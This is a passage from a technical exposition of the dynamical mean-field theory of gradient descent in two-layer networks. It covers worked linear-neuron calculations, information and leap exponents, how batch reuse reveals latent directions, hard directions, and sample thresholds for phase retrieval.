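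The two-step calculation above contains the same quantities. The constants c_11 and c_10 are R_ℓ(1,1) and R_ℓ(1,0), the factor 1 − ηc_11 is R_θ(2,0), and G(t) corresponds to −√d times an entry of h(t+1). That calculation had no signal term because its labels did not depend on the inputs. To handle labels that depend on the inputs, Celentano and colleagues (2021) add the latent directions to the weight matrix as extra neurons with fixed weights. The pre-activations of these neurons are the latent projections, so the gradient coefficients of the trained neurons can depend on them as on any other pre-activation.

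The equation for Θ is linear, with nonrandom coefficients. Randomly rotating the input space does not change how training proceeds, so one can take the entries of Θ(0) and Θ_∗ to be Gaussian, and Θ(t) then stays Gaussian at every step. The equation for V, however, is nonlinear because the gradient coefficients are nonlinear functions of the pre-activations. For example, a neuron with σ(z) = z² and half the squared error as its loss has r = 2v(v² − y), so V(1) contains the cube of the Gaussian variable W(0).

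The definitions look circular, since the kernels determine the processes and the processes determine the kernels. But one can solve them in order of time:

1. The starting weights are random unit vectors, independent of the data, so C_θ(0,0) is the identity matrix and C_θ(0,∗) is zero. This fixes the distribution of W(0) and W_∗. There is no memory yet, so V(0) = W(0).
2. Averaging over V(0) and the label gives C_ℓ(0,0), R_ℓ(0,0) and R_ℓ(0,∗).
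3. These determine G(0) and hence Θ(1).
4. Averaging over Θ(1) gives C_θ(1,0), C_θ(1,1), C_θ(1,∗) and R_θ(1,0).
5. These determine W(1) and V(1), and the cycle repeats.

No quantity depends on a later step, so the solution exists and is unique.

Montanari and Wang prove that these equations describe gradient descent when the activation function has two continuous, bounded derivatives and the loss has bounded first and second derivatives with respect to the prediction. The first condition excludes the activation function max(0, x). If the labels and the activation function are bounded, they can relax the condition on the loss to polynomial growth, which admits the squared loss.

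### Reading off overlaps and errors

The overlap of neuron j with latent direction u_r after t steps is

|C_θ(t,∗)_jr| / √(C_θ(t,t)_jj).

The numerator is the limit of the inner product between the weight vector and the latent direction, and the denominator is the limit of the weight vector's length.

Both errors use the network's output function, f(v) = (1/m) Σ_j a_j σ(v_j + b_j). A new example has never influenced the weights, so its pre-activations have no memory term:

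test error = E[ℓ(y, f(W(t)))], training error = E[ℓ(y, f(V(t)))].

The generalisation gap is therefore due entirely to the memory term.

The equations also give quantities that involve several steps. Montanari and Wang's result covers the average, over coordinates or over examples, of any locally Lipschitz function with at most quadratic growth in the whole history. For instance, the squared distance neuron j moves between steps s and t tends to C_θ(t,t)_jj − 2C_θ(t,s)_jj + C_θ(s,s)_jj.

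### A linear neuron, worked by hand

The simplest example has one neuron with σ(z) = z and a_1 = 1, and a starting weight vector of length 1. The loss is half the squared difference between output and label, and we set δ = 2 and η = 1/2. All labels are zero, so the network should learn to output zero, and its gradient coefficient equals its pre-activation, r = v. We measure training and test error by the squared difference, without the factor of one half, so the test error equals the squared length of the weight vector.

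At step 0, W(0) has variance 1 and V(0) = W(0). Hence C_ℓ(0,0) = 1, R_ℓ(0,0) = 1, and G(0) has variance 1/δ = 1/2. The first step gives

Θ(1) = Θ(0) − ½Θ(0) + ½G(0) = ½Θ(0) + ½G(0).

The variance of Θ(1) is 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, which is the test error, and its covariance with Θ(0) is 0.5. W(0) and W(1) have the same variances and covariance. Since R_θ(1,0) = 1 and η/δ = 1/4, the training pre-activation is

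V(1) = W(1) − ¼W(0).

Its variance is 0.375 + 1/16 − 2 · ¼ · 0.5 = 0.1875, which is the training error. After one step on two examples per dimension, the training error is half the test error.

A linear neuron is simple enough to check without DMFT. The step multiplies the weight vector by I − ηS, where S = XᵀX/n. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the eigenvalues of S in the proportional regime, and its first three moments are 1, 1 + 1/δ and 1 + 3/δ + 1/δ². For δ = 2 they are 1, 1.5 and 2.75. Because the starting vector is independent of the data, w(0)ᵀS^k w(0) tends to the k-th moment. The test error is therefore the average of (1 − ηλ)² over the eigenvalues λ:

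1 − 2η · 1 + η² · 1.5 = 1 − 1 + 0.375 = 0.375.

The training error is the average of λ(1 − ηλ)²:

1 − 2η · 1.5 + η² · 2.75 = 1 − 1.5 + 0.6875 = 0.1875.

Both agree with the DMFT result.

A second step brings in the delayed effects. Now R_ℓ(1,1) = 1, R_ℓ(1,0) = −1/4 and R_θ(2,0) = 1/2, so

Θ(2) = ½Θ(1) + ⅛Θ(0) + ½G(1), V(2) = W(2) − ¼V(1) − ⅛V(0).

The noise terms G(0) and G(1) have covariance 1/8 because both gradients are computed from the same examples. The test error is 0.227 and the training error is 0.082. A check using the fourth and fifth moments of the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the same values. The table compares these errors with the test error when each step uses the same number of new examples, and when the number of examples per dimension is unlimited.

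| Step | Training error, same data | Test error, same data | Test error, new data each step | Test error, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.227 | 0.141 | 0.063 |

Reusing the data in the second step does not affect the test error after the first. After two steps, the test error is 0.227, but a calculation that ignored the reuse would give 0.141. Reuse raises the error in this example because the only thing to learn is to shrink the weights, and the second step repeats the sampling errors of the first.

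Changing the label to y = z, the projection on a single latent direction, shows the effect of the signal term. The gradient coefficient becomes v − z, so R_ℓ(0,∗) = −1, and G(0) now has variance 1. The first step gives Θ(1) = ½Θ(0) + ½Θ_∗ + ½G(0). The weights then have inner product 0.5 with the latent direction and squared length 0.75, so their overlap with it is 0.5/√0.75 ≈ 0.58. The test error falls from 2 to 0.75 and the training error from 2 to 0.375.

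The squared loss with a linear activation function does not meet Montanari and Wang's conditions, because neither the loss's derivative nor the network's output is bounded. The 2021 paper by Celentano and colleagues covers this case, because its theorem requires only that the gradient coefficients be Lipschitz functions with Lipschitz derivatives, which r = v satisfies.

### From spin glasses to gradient flow

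The equations come from the study of spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms interact through couplings of random sign and strength. In the early 1980s, Haim Sompolinsky and Annette Zippelius studied how such a material changes over time in a model where every atom interacts with every other. They replaced the system with a single typical atom, subject to Gaussian noise and to a force that depends on the atom's own past. The correlation function C measures how much the system still resembles an earlier state, and the response function R measures the lasting effect of a small magnetic field applied earlier. In gradient descent, the weights replace the atoms and the random data replace the couplings.

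The memory comes from following one coordinate and averaging over the rest. Gradient descent itself has none, since its next weights depend only on the data and the current weights. But a single coordinate's next value also depends on all the other coordinates, which its past values have influenced. A description that averages over the others therefore has to include that past explicitly.

Physicists derived these equations by heuristic arguments, and later used the same approach to study learning in problems such as phase retrieval. Gérard Ben Arous and Alice Guionnet first proved them for a spin glass in the 1990s. Their proofs and most later ones relied on the random thermal noise that drives the atoms. Full-batch gradient descent has no such noise, because it is deterministic after its random start. The reduction to AMP doesn't need thermal noise because it uses the randomness of the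 data matrix instead.

Celentano and colleagues used the reduction in 2021 to prove the equations for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent in which the step size goes to zero and the weights change continuously. The equations become

V(t) = W(t) − (1/δ) ∫_0^t R_θ(t,s) r(s) ds,

dΘ(t)/dt = −Γ(t)Θ(t) − ∫_0^t R_ℓ(t,s)Θ(s) ds − R_ℓ(t,∗)Θ_∗ + G(t).

Γ(t), the continuous-time counterpart of R_ℓ(t,t), is the average derivative of the gradient coefficients with respect to the current pre-activations. It is separate from the integral because it does not shrink with the step size η, while each R_ℓ(t,s) with s < t shrinks in proportion to η. In the linear example, R_ℓ(1,0) was −η/δ. The theorem also allows weight decay and a loss that changes during training.

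The proof first replaces gradient flow on a time interval from 0 to T with gradient descent of step size η. The per-coordinate error goes to zero with η, uniformly in n and d. Gradient descent takes T/η steps, a fixed number for each η, so the AMP reduction applies as n and d go to infinity. Finally, the discrete equations must converge to the continuous ones as η goes to zero. Because the error bound is uniform, the proof can take n and d to infinity before taking η to zero.

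Celentano and colleagues regard the last part as the main technical challenge, and they also have to prove that the continuous equations have a solution. To do this, they start from a guess for the kernels C_ℓ, R_ℓ and Γ, solve for Θ, compute C_θ and R_θ, solve for V, and obtain new versions of the original kernels. Each round of this procedure at least halves the distance between any two guesses, measured with exponentially less weight on later times. Repeated rounds therefore converge to a single solution. The bounds this argument gives on the kernels can grow exponentially with time, so it provides little information by itself about very long training.

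The 2021 paper shows that when training converges exponentially fast, the limits satisfy a finite set of equations that do not involve time. For convex losses, under mild further conditions, these equations match the known ones for the minimiser of the training loss. Exponential convergence holds for a strongly convex loss if δ > 1, and for any convex loss with weight decay. In the strongly convex case, a heuristic calculation also gives the exact rate. For the linear neuron with δ = 2, the weights shrink at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue in the Marchenko–Pastur law, (1 − 1/√2)² ≈ 0.086, compared with a rate of 1 for unlimited data. A two-layer network with a nonlinear activation function generally has a non-convex loss, and it is still an open problem when training converges exponentially fast in such cases.

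### What it costs to solve the equations

The equations contain neither n nor d, so the computation needed to solve them depends only on the width and the number of steps. It still grows quickly with the number of steps, because every kernel has an entry for each pair of steps and updating an entry requires a sum over the steps in between. Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAMITE*, report that a direct solution over N steps takes order N³ operations and order N² memory.

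For a network of ten neurons trained for 1,000 steps, each kernel holds about 500,000 matrices of size 10 × 10, or 50 million numbers. A training set with n = 15,000 and d = 5,000 has 75 million entries, so for a run this long, solving the equations takes at least as much memory as simulating the network directly. Doubling the number of steps doubles the computation for the simulation but multiplies it by about eight for the equations. For long runs, the equations' advantages are that they have no finite-size error and that one can prove things about them.

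The averages over V(t) require additional computation. They have a closed form for a linear neuron but generally not for a nonlinear one, so the usual approach is to draw many random paths of V and average over them. The resulting error shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of paths, and it carries over into later steps. For continuous time, one first has to put time on a grid. *Short-term plasticity recalls forgotten memories through a trampoline mechanism* (2025), a paper on large networks of model neurons, describes the standard procedure of simulating the process with its memory term, recomputing the kernels, and repeating until they stop changing. Gradient descent with a fixed step size doesn't require this repetition because one can solve its equations in a single pass forward in time.

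Lang and colleagues reduce the computation by using a non-uniform grid. The kernels usually change fastest when the two times are close together, so the program stores many points there and fewer for the distant past. It also discards old points when interpolation can replace them within a set tolerance. Its running time eventually grows only linearly with the simulated time. On spin-glass models it reaches times of about 10 million, compared with about 1,000 for earlier programs with a uniform grid. But the memory kernels in those models are explicit formulas in C and R. In a nonlinear network, each new kernel value requires an average over the paths of V, so a better grid removes only part of the computation.

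## What can a network learn in a constant number of steps?

The DMFT equations describe gradient descent after any fixed number of steps, so they determine which latent directions the network has learned by then. Which directions it learns depends heavily on whether training reuses examples. We start with training on fresh examples because its theory is older and needs no memory term.

### Fresh examples and the information exponent

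With new examples at every step, the pre-activation v of a unit weight vector and the latent projection z are standard Gaussians whose correlation is, up to sign, the overlap ρ. Hermite polynomials turn this fact into a formula for the speed of learning. The first four are

He_1(z) = z, He_2(z) = z² − 1, He_3(z) = z³ − 3z, He_4(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

Hermite polynomials of different orders are uncorrelated, even when one is evaluated at v and the other at z. When both have order j, E[He_j(v) He_j(z)] = j! ρ^j.

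Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced the information exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. For a single-index target y = h(z), the information exponent κ is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which E[h(z) He_j(z)] is not zero. It is 1 for tanh(z), 2 for phase retrieval and 3 for He_3(z).

If the activation function also has a He_κ component, the leading overlap-dependent term in the test error is proportional to ρ^κ, so its slope is proportional to ρ^(κ−1). At a random start with d = 5,000, this factor is 1 for κ = 1, about 0.014 for κ = 2 and about 0.0002 for κ = 3.

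We can roughly estimate the number of steps from these slopes, assuming each step uses one new example. On average, a step raises ρ by about ηρ^(κ−1). But the example's input vector has length √d, so the step also adds about η²d to the squared length of the weight vector in useless directions, which lowers ρ by about η²dρ. For ρ to grow, η can therefore be at most about ρ^(κ−2)/d. For κ > 2, progress is slowest at the start, where ρ = 1/√d. There η can be at most about d^(−κ/2), and doubling the overlap takes about d^(κ−1) steps. For κ = 2, every doubling takes about d steps, and reaching a constant overlap takes about log d doublings. For κ = 1, the slope doesn't depend on ρ, and about d steps suffice.

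Ben Arous and colleagues proved these rates. They also found that, except in the easiest problems, the initial search for a non-negligible overlap uses nearly all the data, and the error falls quickly afterward.

Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed but not the number of examples. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024) compared the options in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*. The table gives their rates, without constant factors.

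| Information exponent κ | Example | Steps with one new example each | Steps with order d new examples each | Examples needed to learn in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tanh(z) | d | 1 | d |
| 2 | z² | d log d | log d | d² |
| 3 | He_3(z) | d² | d | d³ |
| κ > 2 | He_κ(z) | d^(κ−1) | d^(κ−2) | d^κ |

The entries in the fourth column that grow with d are educated guesses, because the paper's proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. For He_3 and d = 5,000, the third column gives 25 million examples. Dandi and colleagues note in their paper on reusing batches that smoothing the loss lowers this to d^(κ/2), or about 350,000. The d^(κ/2) scaling matches a lower bound for algorithms that use the labels only through averages of the label times a function of the input.

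### Several directions and the leap exponent

When there are several latent directions, finding one can make another easier to find. An example is y = z_1 + z_1z_2. The label is correlated with z_1 but not with z_2, since E[y z_2] = 0, so a first step on order d fresh examples finds only u_1. Once the pre-activations depend on z_1, the gradient can depend on how the label varies with z_2 at a given value of z_1. This relation is linear with slope z_1, so the second step finds u_2.

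If the target is instead y = z_1 + He_3(z_2), the relation between the label and z_2 is still of order three once z_1 is known. The leap exponent is the largest such order encountered when the network learns the directions in the most favourable sequence. It is 1 for z_1 + z_1z_2 and 3 for z_1 + He_3(z_2). For a single-index target, it equals the information exponent.

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjectured that one-pass training takes time d to the power max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. This agrees with the table's third column if each step takes about d operations. They proved a version of the conjecture for a class of targets, with technical changes to the training procedure. In their analysis, the network moves from one saddle to the next. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction.

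Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues describe exactly which directions the first layer learns in t steps when each step uses a fresh batch of order d examples. They define a sequence of subspaces that starts with U_0 = {0}. For each fixed value of the input's projection on U_t, the target has an average slope in the remaining directions. U_(t+1) is U_t extended by the directions of all these slopes. With enough neurons and a polynomial activation function of at least the target's degree, the first-layer weights after t steps have weakly recovered U_t and no latent direction perpendicular to it. If the sequence stops growing before it fills the latent space, the first layer cannot learn the remaining directions in any fixed number of steps with fresh batches of this size.

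### How the second use of an example reveals a new direction

Reusing the batch changes this conclusion. The argument of Dandi and colleagues needs only two steps and one neuron. Let a be the neuron's output weight, including the factor 1/m, and let the loss be half the squared difference between label and output. The network's output should be zero at the start, which the paper ensures by creating neurons in pairs with equal starting weights and opposite output weights. The gradient coefficient of example i in the first step is then

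r_i(0) = −a y_i σ′(v_i(0)).

In the first step, the weight vector's component along the latent direction u grows by

(ηa/n) Σ_i y_i σ′(v_i(0)) z_i → ηa E[σ′(v(0))] E[y z].

The starting pre-activation is independent of the projection z and the label, so the average splits into two factors. With k latent directions, every neuron moves along the same vector, Σ_r E[y z_r] u_r. So the first step finds at most one direction, and only if the label is linearly correlated with it.

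Now suppose E[y z] = 0. After the first step the weights contain no information about u. The pre-activations of the training examples are another matter:

v_i(1) = g_i + (ηa/δ) y_i σ′(v_i(0)).

The Gaussian part g_i is independent of z_i because the overlap is still zero. But the second term, the example's own contribution, contains the label y_i, which depends on z_i. Dandi and colleagues call this dependence hidden progress because it does not show up in the overlap or in any prediction on new inputs.

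In the second step, the component along u grows by

(ηa/n) Σ_i y_i σ′(v_i(1)) z_i → ηa E[y σ′(v(1)) z],

apart from a term that involves the network's own output. This limit is the one place where the argument needs DMFT, because the terms of the sum are no longer independent. Once y is known, nothing else in v(1) depends on z. Averaging over g and v(0) with y held fixed therefore gives

E[y σ′(v(1)) z] = E[F(y) z], with F(y) = y · E[σ′(g + (ηa/δ) y σ′(v(0)))].

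The second step on reused data thus has the same effect on the overlap, up to a constant factor, as a first step on data with each label y_i replaced by F(y_i). With fresh data, the pre-activation would lack the term containing y, so F(y) would be a constant times y and the gain would again be zero.

For example, the ReLU activation max(0, x) has derivative 0 for negative pre-activations, so an example affects the neuron only while its pre-activation is positive. If a is positive, the first step lowers the pre-activations of examples with negative labels, and those with large negative labels are the most likely to drop out. Suppose, to simplify, that exactly the examples with labels below −2 drop out. For the target He_3, these are the examples with z < −2. The average of yz over all examples is 0, and the dropped ones contribute 0.43 to it, so the others contribute −0.43. The second step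 therefore moves the weights along −u, which counts as an overlap just as a move along u does. For He_4, dropping examples by label removes z and −z equally often, so the average of yz stays at 0.

### The third Hermite polynomial, and the theorem

For a smooth activation function one can expand F in powers of the label. The proof makes this simple by adding weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, and choosing ηλ = 1. The first step then erases the starting weights, and what remains of the pre-activation is proportional to a:

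v(1) = a[(η/δ) y σ′(v(0)) + ξ],

where ξ is Gaussian noise independent of z. Expanding σ′ around zero produces terms with y, y², y³ and so on. The gain along u is non-zero if some power of the label is correlated with z.

For y = He_3(z), the first power gives E[y z] = E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0. The second gives E[y² z] = 0 because y² is even in z. For the third,

E[y³ z] = E[z¹⁰] − 9E[z⁸] + 27E[z⁶] − 27E[z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

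The coefficient of y³ in the expansion of σ′(v(1)) y is ½ σ‴(0) (ηa/δ)² σ′(v(0))². To leading order in a, two steps therefore produce a component of

162 · ηa · (ηa/δ)² · σ‴(0) · E[σ′(v(0))²]

along u. The network's own output adds only terms of higher order in the output weights here. The expression contains no d, so the overlap does not vanish as the dimension grows.

The general theorem of Dandi and colleagues assumes the following:

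- The activation function σ is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. Polynomials bound its derivatives.
- The average of σ′(z) over a standard Gaussian z is not zero, and neither is any derivative of σ at zero.
- The link function has derivatives that polynomials bound.
- The neurons come in pairs as above, with random Gaussian output weights that stay fixed.

Let P be the set of latent directions v for which E[F(y)⟨v, x⟩] = 0 for every polynomial F. For any δ > 0, there are a step size η > 0 and a weight decay λ > 0 such that a wide enough network weakly recovers every latent direction perpendicular to P after two steps on the same n = δd examples. If instead this expectation is zero for every latent direction v and every analytic F, the overlaps tend to zero at every fixed step t.

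Each condition on σ is used in a step of the proof. The derivatives at zero are the coefficients of the expansion, so if one of them vanished, the expansion could lose the only useful power of the label. Because σ is analytic, the gain is an analytic function of a. Such a function vanishes only at isolated points unless it is zero everywhere, so a random output weight almost surely avoids those points. The derivative condition rules out tanh(x), whose even derivatives vanish at zero, but tanh(x + b) satisfies it for almost every offset b.

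The theorem shows that a suitable step size and weight decay exist, but not that the usual ones work, and it doesn't give the size of the overlap. It still refutes a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing a batch could lower the number of examples needed for a target of leap κ only to order d^(κ/2), or order d if that is larger. Order d is enough for He_3 and many other targets.

A statistician who knew about the problem could get the same benefit by cubing the labels and averaging y_i³ x_i over the examples. The new finding is that ordinary gradient descent transforms the labels without anyone choosing a transformation.

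Reusing batches also speeds up learning of targets that fresh batches can learn. For y = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3, fresh batches find one direction per step and need three steps. With reuse, two steps find all three directions, because E[y² z_2] and E[y² z_3] both equal 2. When the network already knows some directions, the transformation can depend on the input's projections onto them as well as on the label, which combines the two mechanisms.

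### What the simulations show

Dandi and colleagues compared training on one reused batch with training on a new batch of the same size at every step. They trained a single ReLU neuron with d = 5,000, n = 3d = 15,000 and η = 0.1, and averaged over 32 runs.

| Target | Information exponent | New batch each step | Same batch each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) | 1 | finds u | finds u |
| He_3(z) | 3 | does not find u | finds u in two steps |
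| He_4(z) | 4 | does not find u | does not find u |

The simulated overlaps followed the DMFT predictions. In the second row, the network trained on new batches used more distinct examples than the one trained on the same batch, but still learned nothing.

The two-step theorem does not cover these runs, because ReLU is not analytic and a single neuron cannot form a pair with opposite output weights. The result for He_3 is therefore evidence that the mechanism does not depend on those conditions. The ReLU example above suggests why. The Gaussian part of the pre-activation smooths out the jump in σ′, so F is still a smooth nonlinear function of the label.

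Two more experiments used two latent directions and two ReLU neurons. For a target with leap exponent 3, both methods found the direction linearly correlated with the label in the first step, but only reuse found the other direction, again at the second step. For a symmetric sum of two neurons, s(z_1) + s(z_2), both methods found u_1 + u_2 and neither found u_1 − u_2.

### Easy and hard directions

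He_4 and u_1 − u_2 defeat the two-step argument because no transformation of the label helps. Montanari and Wang give a definition that identifies all such cases, including those in which the network has already learned some directions. Let P be the projection onto a subspace of the latent space, z the vector of all k latent projections, and P⊥z the part of z outside the subspace. The subspace is hard if

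E[Pz | y, P⊥z] = 0.

A subspace is hard if the latent projections Pz inside it have mean zero given the label y and the latent projections P⊥z outside it. Equivalently, no function of y and P⊥z is correlated with Pz. The hard directions are those in the largest hard subspace, and the easy directions are those perpendicular to it. Montanari and Wang stress that "hard" does not refer to computational complexity here. Efficient algorithms can often find hard directions when there are enough examples.

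With a single latent direction u, if u is easy, then some function T satisfies E[T(y) z] ≠ 0, and the average of T(y_i) x_i weakly recovers u at every ratio δ > 0. If u is hard, no method can recover it when δ is small enough.

The definition of Dandi and colleagues conditions on the label alone. The difference matters when finding one direction makes it possible to find another. Suppose the label is 1 if z_1 is between 0 and 0.67 and z_2 is negative, or if z_1 is above 0.67 and z_2 is positive, and 0 otherwise. The two cases are equally likely, so the average of z_2 is zero for either label and no transformation of the label reveals u_2. But the label is correlated with z_1, and when the label is 1, z_1 determines the sign of z_2. u_2 is therefore easy under Montanari and Wang's definition, which is correct because a network that has found u_1 can then find u_2. Montanari and Wang cite Dandi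 and colleagues for the general result that a constant number of steps weakly recovers all easy directions, for typical output weights, enough neurons and suitable choices of step size and activation function.

### How symmetry makes directions hard

The simplest case is an even target, as in phase retrieval or He_4. Because z and −z are equally likely and give the same label, the average of z given the label is zero.

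Exchangeable neurons produce the same situation in a less obvious place. Take s(z) = z + z², so that y = z_1 + z_2 + z_1² + z_2², and write p = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and q = (z_1 − z_2)/√2 for the projections on the sum and difference directions. Then

y = √2 p + p² + q².

Exchanging z_1 and z_2 changes the sign of q but leaves p and y unchanged, so u_1 + u_2 is easy to learn and u_1 − u_2 is hard. Changing one sign in the target breaks this symmetry. The new target, z_1 + z_2 + z_1² − z_2², equals √2 p + 2pq, which is linear in q once p is known. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues saw this contrast in simulations with 256 ReLU neurons, d = 512 and four fresh examples per dimension at each step. For a target with two identical neurons, the gradient kept pointing along u_1 + u_2. For the target (z_1 − z_1²) + (z_2 + z_2²), it turned towards u_1 − u_2 at the second step.

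Missing a hard direction limits how well the network can predict. The same paper proves that if a network of fixed width has learned only part of the latent space, its expected squared error cannot fall below the label's conditional variance given the learned projections, whatever bounded output weights it uses. In the symmetric example, the conditional variance given p is the variance of q², which is 2. The label's total variance is 6, so a network that has learned only u_1 + u_2 can account for at most two thirds of it.

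A target can be hard to learn without being even. The product y = z_1z_2z_3 is odd, since reversing all three signs reverses the label. But reversing z_1 and z_2 together leaves the label unchanged, so the average of z_1 given y is zero, and the same holds for z_2 and z_3. The three-dimensional latent space is therefore hard as a whole. If z_2 and z_3 were known, z_1 could be computed from the label and u_1 would not be hard to learn, but gradient descent cannot start this process because all three directions are hidden at once. Dandi and colleagues tested the target z_1z_2z_3 + He_3(z_4) with four ReLU neurons, d = 10,000, n = 5d and η = 0.2. The network found u_4, but its overlap with the other three directions stayed negligible.

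For a polynomial target, a direction v is hard only if it is uncorrelated with every power of the label, meaning E[y^k ⟨v, x⟩] = 0 for all k. This condition imposes infinitely many equations on finitely many coefficients, so Dandi and colleagues expect typical polynomials to have no hard directions, though they leave the proof to future work. Important exceptions include phase retrieval, which is a practical problem, and targets that are themselves networks with identical neurons, since these always have the exchange symmetry.

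### Why the overlap with hard directions stays at zero

The impossibility result of Dandi and colleagues applies only when every latent direction is hard. Montanari and Wang extend it to targets with both easy and hard directions, and they assume that the activation function has two bounded derivatives instead of assuming that it is analytic. They prove their result by analyzing the DMFT equations one step at a time.

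We split the latent projections W_∗ of a typical training example into an easy part Z_E and a hard part Z_H. At the start, the overlaps with all latent directions are zero in the limit. We assume that the overlaps with the hard directions remain zero through step t.

1. The Gaussian variables W(0), …, W(t) are jointly Gaussian with Z_H, and their covariance with Z_H is the overlap, which is zero. Hence they are independent of Z_H. They may depend on Z_E.
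2. Since the memory term depends only on earlier pre-activations and the label, V(t) is a function of the label, Z_E and noise that is independent of the latent projections and the label.
3. The gradient coefficients r(t) are a function of V(t) and the label, so the same is true of them. By the definition of hard directions, E[r(t) Z_Hᵀ] = 0.
4. Stein's lemma writes this average as the hard part of R_ℓ(t,∗) plus a sum of the response kernels R_ℓ(t,s) times the overlaps at steps s ≤ t. Those overlaps are zero, so the hard part of R_ℓ(t,∗) is zero too.
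5. In the equation for Θ(t+1), the signal term R_ℓ(t,∗)Θ_∗ therefore has no component along the hard directions. The earlier weights have none by assumption, and the noise G(t) is independent of Θ_∗. The overlap is still zero at step t + 1, and the argument starts again.

Reuse cannot help with a hard direction. Self-contact gives the pre-activation access to the label, and through the label to z, but the label contains no information about the sign of the projection onto a hard direction. Memorising the label more strongly, through more steps or a larger step size, therefore does not help.

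The lemmas also apply to methods that use the weights from all t steps. If one applies any bounded continuous function to the weight history of each input coordinate, the resulting vector's overlap with the hard directions still tends to zero. Stopping early, averaging the weights over time or combining several steps therefore does not help recover those directions.

The result holds for every sample ratio δ, but only when the number of steps stays fixed while d grows. In a network of finite size, the overlap with a hard direction starts at about 1/√d, not zero. If each step multiplied it by a constant factor greater than 1, it would reach a constant size after about log d steps, and an analysis with fixed t would miss this growth. The pre-activations can also depend on the hard projections even when the average is zero. In phase retrieval, the first step makes v(1) depend on z², so examples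 with large and small |z| get different gradient coefficients. This cannot tilt the gradient towards u, but it affects the curvature of the loss along u, which can make a small overlap grow.

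## How many samples does gradient descent need, compared with the best efficient algorithms?

The average gradient contains no information about a hard direction, so gradient descent has to find the direction through the curvature of the training loss. Montanari and Wang prove that this curvature becomes informative above a sample ratio δ_NN, which they calculate. Above δ_NN, after enough steps, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the first-layer weights) has a negative eigenvalue outside the bulk of the others, and the corresponding eigenvector overlaps with a hard direction. A small overlap can then grow from step to step. Montanari and Wang conjecture that gradient descent begins to learn hard directions at the same ratio.

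Phase retrieval, y = z², is a good test case. Its only latent direction, u, is hard, and theory gives 1/2 as the exact ratio above which an efficient method can weakly recover it.

### A single neuron on phase retrieval

Montanari and Wang trained one neuron with a_1 = 1 and b_1 = 0 by full-batch gradient descent from a random unit vector, trying two activation functions. The first, GeLU, is σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. It resembles a smoothed max(0, z). The second, which they call Quad, is σ(z) = 9(1 − e^(−z²/9)). It is close to z² for small z but levels off at 9. They used the Huber loss, which equals half the squared error for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that. Because its slope never exceeds 1, the few examples with very large labels cannot dominate the Hessian.

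The experiments used d = 1000, 2000, 3000 and 4000 and a range of sample ratios, with 60 runs for each combination. Each run used new data, a new latent direction and new starting weights. A run lasted at most 1,000 steps and counted as a success if the final overlap was at least 0.5.

The success rate climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around δ = 6 for GeLU and around δ = 3.6 for Quad. The final overlap jumps from about 0 to about 1 at the same ratios, so the cutoff of 0.5 makes little difference. At d = 4000, the GeLU neuron needs about 24,000 examples to find a single direction, and the Quad neuron about 14,400. Montanari and Wang chose the step sizes from a grid for the best accuracy (η = 1.5 for GeLU and η = 0.25 for Quad), so a careless choice of step size does not explain these numbers.

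The experiments locate the transition well for these dimensions but are weaker evidence about the limit of large d. With 60 runs, a success rate of one half has a standard error of 6 to 7 percentage points. More importantly, the time needed to escape from a random start grows like log d. The natural logarithm of d rises only from 6.9 to 8.3 between d = 1000 and d = 4000, so a slow drift of the transition with log d would be hard to see.

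Networks with more neurons seem to need fewer examples. With five GeLU neurons, the transition came at about δ = 3.5. Part of the improvement could come from how Montanari and Wang measured success, since they counted only the neuron with the largest overlap. The effective step size also changed, because each neuron's gradient contains the factor 1/m and they kept η at 1.5. This factor alone made each neuron's steps five times smaller. When they increased width and dimension together, from 4 neurons at d = 400 to 12 neurons at d = 1200, the transition moved to slightly higher ratios. It is not known whether the threshold keeps falling as the width grows at fixed d, because larger simulations required too much computation.

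### How the predicted threshold rises during training

The Hessian changes as the weights move, so each step t has its own threshold. To compute it, Montanari and Wang solve the DMFT equations up to step t with 900,000 random samples and check whether the Hessian has an informative eigenvalue at least 0.01 below the bulk. They use bisection to find the smallest ratio δ at which it does.

For GeLU, the threshold rises from about 4.35 at the random start to about 5.85 after 10 steps. For Quad, it rises from 2.0 to 3.2 over the same period. The calculation stops at step 25, so Montanari and Wang estimate the long-time value by fitting a polynomial of degree four in 1/t and evaluating it at 1/t = 0. This gives about 6.05 for GeLU (elsewhere they round it to 6.0) and about 3.6 for Quad. The extrapolation matters less for GeLU, where the limit is only about 0.2 above the value at step 10, than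 for Quad, where it is about 0.4 above a smaller value.

A likely reason for the rise is that training fits the labels. For one neuron, the Hessian is

(1/n) Σ_i g_i x_i x_iᵀ, with g_i = ℓ″ σ′(v_i)² + ℓ′ σ″(v_i),

where v_i is the pre-activation of example i, and ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first two derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction. With a convex loss, the first term is never negative, so all negative curvature comes from the second term. That term is proportional to ℓ′, which shrinks as the prediction approaches the label. A network that has partly memorised its examples therefore has less negative curvature left to follow.

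Since the threshold is lower early on, a network of moderate size might learn the direction at a ratio below δ_NN, as Montanari and Wang mention. There was little time for this in their experiments. At d = 4000, the overlap starts at about 0.016 and has to grow about 32-fold to reach 0.5, which within 10 steps requires growth of at least 41% per step on average. Growth is slow close to the threshold because the informative eigenvalue barely differs from the edge of the bulk or from zero.

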